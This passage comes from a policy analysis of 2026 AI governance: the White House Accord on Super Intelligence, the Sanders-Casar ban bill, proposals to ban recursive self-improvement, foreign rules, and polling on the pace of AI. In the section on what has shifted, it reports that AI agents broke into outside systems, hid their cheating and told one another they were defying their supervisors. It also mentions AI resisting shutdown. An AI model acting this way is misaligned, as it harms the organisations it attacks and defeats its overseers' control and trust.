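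His tone changed during the autumn, but his policy changed much less. On 4 October, according to the Washington Examiner, he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. In early November he told Reuters "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the US far behind China. On 19 November, Bloomberg reported, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation". Setting up a task force suggests that he did not think the danger was a hoax, but he did not accept a slower pace in any of these statements.

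The administration's AI plan favours some safety research without restricting any capability research. AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, a summary of the government's strategy, lists interpretability and evaluations among the research priorities, alongside the removal of regulations.

### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of major AI companies met at the White House over a one-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Basu summarises the terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police.

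The Accord, which Trump called "morally binding", has no legal force, as Kanchwala points out in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*. A company that ignored it would therefore risk embarrassment rather than a fine. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", and Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make the framework binding. Amodei called the Accord "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were already taking responsibility.

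The Accord would slow nobody down even if every signer kept to it. Its outside evaluators could still help to enforce a later restriction.

On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling the federal government to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI", and he asked Congress to put the new term into law. If Congress does so, a ban on superintelligence will need to define the term carefully so that it doesn't sound like a ban on chatbots.

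### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a much stricter plan on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*).

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence more broadly than most writers on the subject, who reserve the word for AI far more capable than people. Under the act, a system counts as superintelligent if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. A system also counts if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

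The pause would last until a new cabinet department for AI was running and had set rules and procedures for reviewing models. After that, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026), developers would need federal approval to deploy an advanced system. The department could start approving systems as soon as it had its rules, even if alignment research had made no progress. The ban on superintelligence would remain even if researchers solved alignment, and a safety-only halt would end at a different point from either the pause or the ban.

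Under the bill, people who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", a term that usually means forced dissolution. The bill would also commit the US to seeking international agreements against superintelligence.

The sponsors' summary lists no exemption for safety research. It does assign the department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to resist shutdown, so some safety work would have to continue under official control. The department's rules would determine whether independent researchers could take part.

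### Whether the bill would outlaw existing models

*Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, argues that the proposed law would already cover frontier models. The bill would ban developing, possessing, funding or deploying any system with even one of six "precursor" characteristics that could lead to superintelligence. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the sponsors' press release described today's models as able to automate research into smarter AI. It also described them as able to get round restrictions and hack into computers, which is another trait on the list.

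This is a strong objection. Anthropic's claim that Claude leads 26 percent of its research and development also suggests that the first trait already exists, though a court would not have to adopt a press release's wording. The penalties worsen the uncertainty because, according to Reason, they cover reckless as well as intentional violations.

On this reading, the bill would take frontier products off the market, much as the safety-only proposal would. It would also restrict safety research more than that proposal would. Researchers cannot look for faults in a model they are not allowed to possess, and the ban covers use inside a company as well as sales. Chen and colleagues' automated alignment experiments depended on agents that could propose and test training methods, which closely resembles automating AI research. A licence for safety researchers would solve this problem, but officials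 would have to decide which projects qualified.

Gary Marcus wants people to boycott generative AI, but he opposes the bill. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years, and supports an AI agency. He objects that the ban would be permanent and that the US would adopt it alone. He also notes that Sanders promoted the bill on social media as an "immediate global PAUSE", which is only part of what it would do, so someone who agreed with the post might not agree with the bill.

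The bill's supporters include employees of the companies it would restrict. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Fortune considers the bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress that has struggled to agree on much milder rules. If it has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

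### A narrower ban and two other bills

In November, Casar posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement. The day before, as Reason notes, METR had estimated that Anthropic's recent progress on well-specified tasks was roughly twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Casar later said that a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement would be an important priority for the next Congress and might win some Republican votes.

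When an interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar referred to the larger bill. That bill does not answer the question, because it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and does not define it. Legislators drafting a narrow bill would also have to choose between banning systems that can do AI research and banning the use of those systems for capability research. A ban on the systems would cover the same models as the precursor clause. A ban on their use would resemble the waiting period in California's SB 27, except that it would never expire, and it could leave safety researchers free to use the best models.

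Sanders had already tried to limit computing power in March, when he introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) in the U.S. Senate. The Act would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Existing chips could still be used for any purpose, so nobody would have to separate safety research from capability research. The moratorium would work well with a cap on research compute, because such a cap weakens as a company's total compute grows. But the moratorium would apply only in the US, so companies could build data centres elsewhere.

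Representative Brad Sherman contrasts the two kinds of research more directly. In *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, his office criticizes society for spending trillions of dollars on making AI more powerful while doing "virtually no research" on keeping it from forming ambitions of its own. "Virtually no research" is an exaggeration, since safety work took about 6 percent of Anthropic's research compute in July. But the imbalance is real, and a legislator who wants to correct it can fund more safety research without banning anything.

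### China, the United Kingdom and the European Union

In September, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the General Assembly that humanity must govern AI "before it governs us". *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI* (Hendrix, 2026) also describes a Security Council meeting at which Altman warned that people could lose control of the future to AI. Neither speech was binding, and any global restriction would depend mainly on the US and China.

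**China.** Trump and President Xi Jinping planned to meet in late September, according to *AI Governance Reaches Crisis Point Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (Hendrix, 2026). The White House then took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed in his second essay. A hotline is useful if an AI system escapes and starts attacking computers in both countries, but it does not limit what either country may build. MIRI's suggestion that the two governments tell each other about major training runs goes further.

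China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for AI to stay under human control. But in August 2025, the State Council set a target of more than 70 percent adoption of new AI devices and agents by 2027, so the government is unlikely to welcome an end to commercial use. China's 2023 rules on generative AI cover services for the public and exempt companies' internal research, whether on safety or capability.

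**The United Kingdom.** Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports that a British bill also seeks to ban superintelligence, but a bill in Parliament rarely becomes law without the government's support. The government has mainly contributed to research. Its AI Security Institute tests frontier models and in 2025 launched the Alignment Project, which gives grants for alignment research. Britain therefore treats safety and capability research differently in its funding, but this doesn't limit capability work.

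The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risks. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts models that exist solely for scientific research, as well as research and development before a model goes on the market. These exemptions apply equally to safety research, such as an interpretability experiment, and capability research, such as a search for a better training algorithm.

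The Chinese and European rules mainly distinguish research from release. This distinction makes sense for misinformation or faulty products, which harm people once they reach the public. It does much less to address recursive self-improvement, which can happen without a release.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. Hendrix collected five national polls from 2026, by Fox News, CBS News with YouGov, Quinnipiac University, AP-NORC and The Economist with YouGov. The polls' margins of error range from 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points.

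| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Sample | Question | Answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News | 23–26 January | 1,005 registered voters | Is the use of AI in the US moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | Too quickly 59, right pace 33, too slowly 6 |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September | 2,051 adults | What should US AI companies do about the speed of research and development? | Stop 12, slow down 43, keep the current pace 37, speed up 7 |
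| Quinnipiac | 24–27 September | 1,202 adults | Should US AI companies stop or slow down until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems, keep the current pace, or move faster? | Stop 30, slow down 47, current pace 14, faster 5 |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September | 2,140 adults | Is AI in the US developing too fast, not fast enough or about right? | Too fast 64, about right 27, not fast enough 8 |
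| The Economist/YouGov | 2–5 October | 1,381 registered voters | Is AI advancing too quickly or too slowly? | Too quickly 71, about right 21, too slowly 1 |

Only two of the polls offered stopping as an answer, and their results differ by 18 points, more than sampling error can explain. The wording probably explains some of the gap, because Quinnipiac's respondents could choose to stop "until their safety can be evaluated", whereas CBS offered a halt with no stated end. People may be much more willing to accept a halt when they know what would end it.

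Neither question describes the safety-only proposal, since neither covers withdrawing products or continuing safety research, and evaluating a system's safety is much easier than making it safe. Support for the full proposal could therefore be well below 30 percent, particularly among people who use a chatbot every day. The larger totals of 55 and 77 percent include people who want to slow down, so they are evidence of support for pacing.

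Democrats are more worried about AI than Republicans, but the gap is smaller than on many issues. In the Economist poll, 82 percent of Democrats and 59 percent of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the CBS poll, 68 percent of Democrats and 41 percent of Republicans wanted companies to stop or slow down. A Republican president who opposes a slowdown therefore disagrees with many of his own voters, though perhaps not most.

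### Why governments resist a full stop

Rivalry with China is the reason Trump gives most openly. He mentioned China when he rejected a slowdown in September and again when he accepted guardrails in November. Whether the US would fall behind depends on the kind of restraint and on whether China takes part. But a president who believes the winner takes everything will be wary of any rule that binds only the US.

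AI investment also supports economic growth. The economist Jason Furman calculated in 2025 that information-processing equipment and software made up 4 percent of the American economy but accounted for 92 percent of its growth in the first half of that year. He guessed that without the AI boom, lower interest rates and electricity prices might have helped other industries make up about half of the lost growth. Losing even half would be painful for a government facing an election. This argument is much stronger against a commercial halt than against a research compute cap, because companies under a cap could keep buying chips to serve customers.

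Armed forces also want the technology. In 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The EU excluded military systems from its AI Act. A halt that covered military work would require armed forces to give up technology they are already paying for, but a halt with an exception like the EU's would let capability research continue in secret military projects, where outside safety researchers could not examine the results.

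The industry also spends heavily on politics. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million in 2026 to a group that supports regulation. It is hard to tell how much either side's spending has changed policy, because politicians who already dislike regulation attract donations from people who agree with them. Trump's views on China, for example, would probably be the same without the money.

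### What has shifted

A series of security failures did more than earlier warnings to put a slowdown on the political agenda. AI agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into other organisations' systems in 2026. When Sanders announced his bill, he cited the attack on Hugging Face, which involved more than a thousand OpenAI agents. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the agents tried to hide their cheating and told one another that they were breaking their supervisors' instructions.

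Politicians also gained new allies as the heads of several AI companies asked for more oversight. Sanders attended a conference on AI with the former Trump adviser Steve Bannon. With midterm elections coming in November, Democrats attacked the administration's resistance to regulation. Possible presidential candidates released their own plans. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, for example, signed an order to speed up a law on independent oversight of AI companies.

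Leicht thinks the change has gone far enough that the "but China" argument will no longer persuade American politicians to leave AI alone. He believes the US lead is large enough, and events are volatile enough, that Congress and the executive branch might soon restrict AI progress without an agreement with China. He made this forecast the day before Trump told foreign leaders that he opposed robust regulation. The forecast is more plausible for Congress than for Trump, unless there is another serious incident.

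Leicht separates three kinds of pacing. Input limits, such as a cap on research compute, reduce the resources that go into AI development. Safety gates require a developer to meet a standard before going further. Speed limits allow only so much progress in a given time. He would combine all three in sequence.

Leicht thinks limits on research inputs such as compute have become popular because they are easy to measure and agree on, but that companies could easily game them. These limits also suit people who want more AI products. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might move compute from research to serving customers, and Leicht sees a similar idea in Sacks's doubts about recursive self-improvement. The slowdown most likely to win support from the industry and the White House would therefore expand commercial use, which the safety-only proposal would end.

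Leicht also makes a case for pacing to people who normally oppose regulation. He argues that if AI advances fast enough to frighten politicians, they may respond with something close to nationalisation, and that slower progress now could prevent this. He also points out that ordinary oversight has trouble keeping up, since a law can take longer to pass than a new model takes to build, and much can go wrong between two quarterly reports. People can accept these arguments without agreeing about the risk of extinction, so the arguments could appeal to many who would never support a halt.

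His main worry is that politicians will act before anyone has designed a good rule. They might shut down a company or two, ban new models, reserve all compute for customers, or call in the chief executives and declare recursive self-improvement illegal. Casar's two-word post is already close to calling for that kind of ban. Such rules are quick to announce because they skip the hard decisions about mixed research, so they could stop a lot of safety research along with the capability research.
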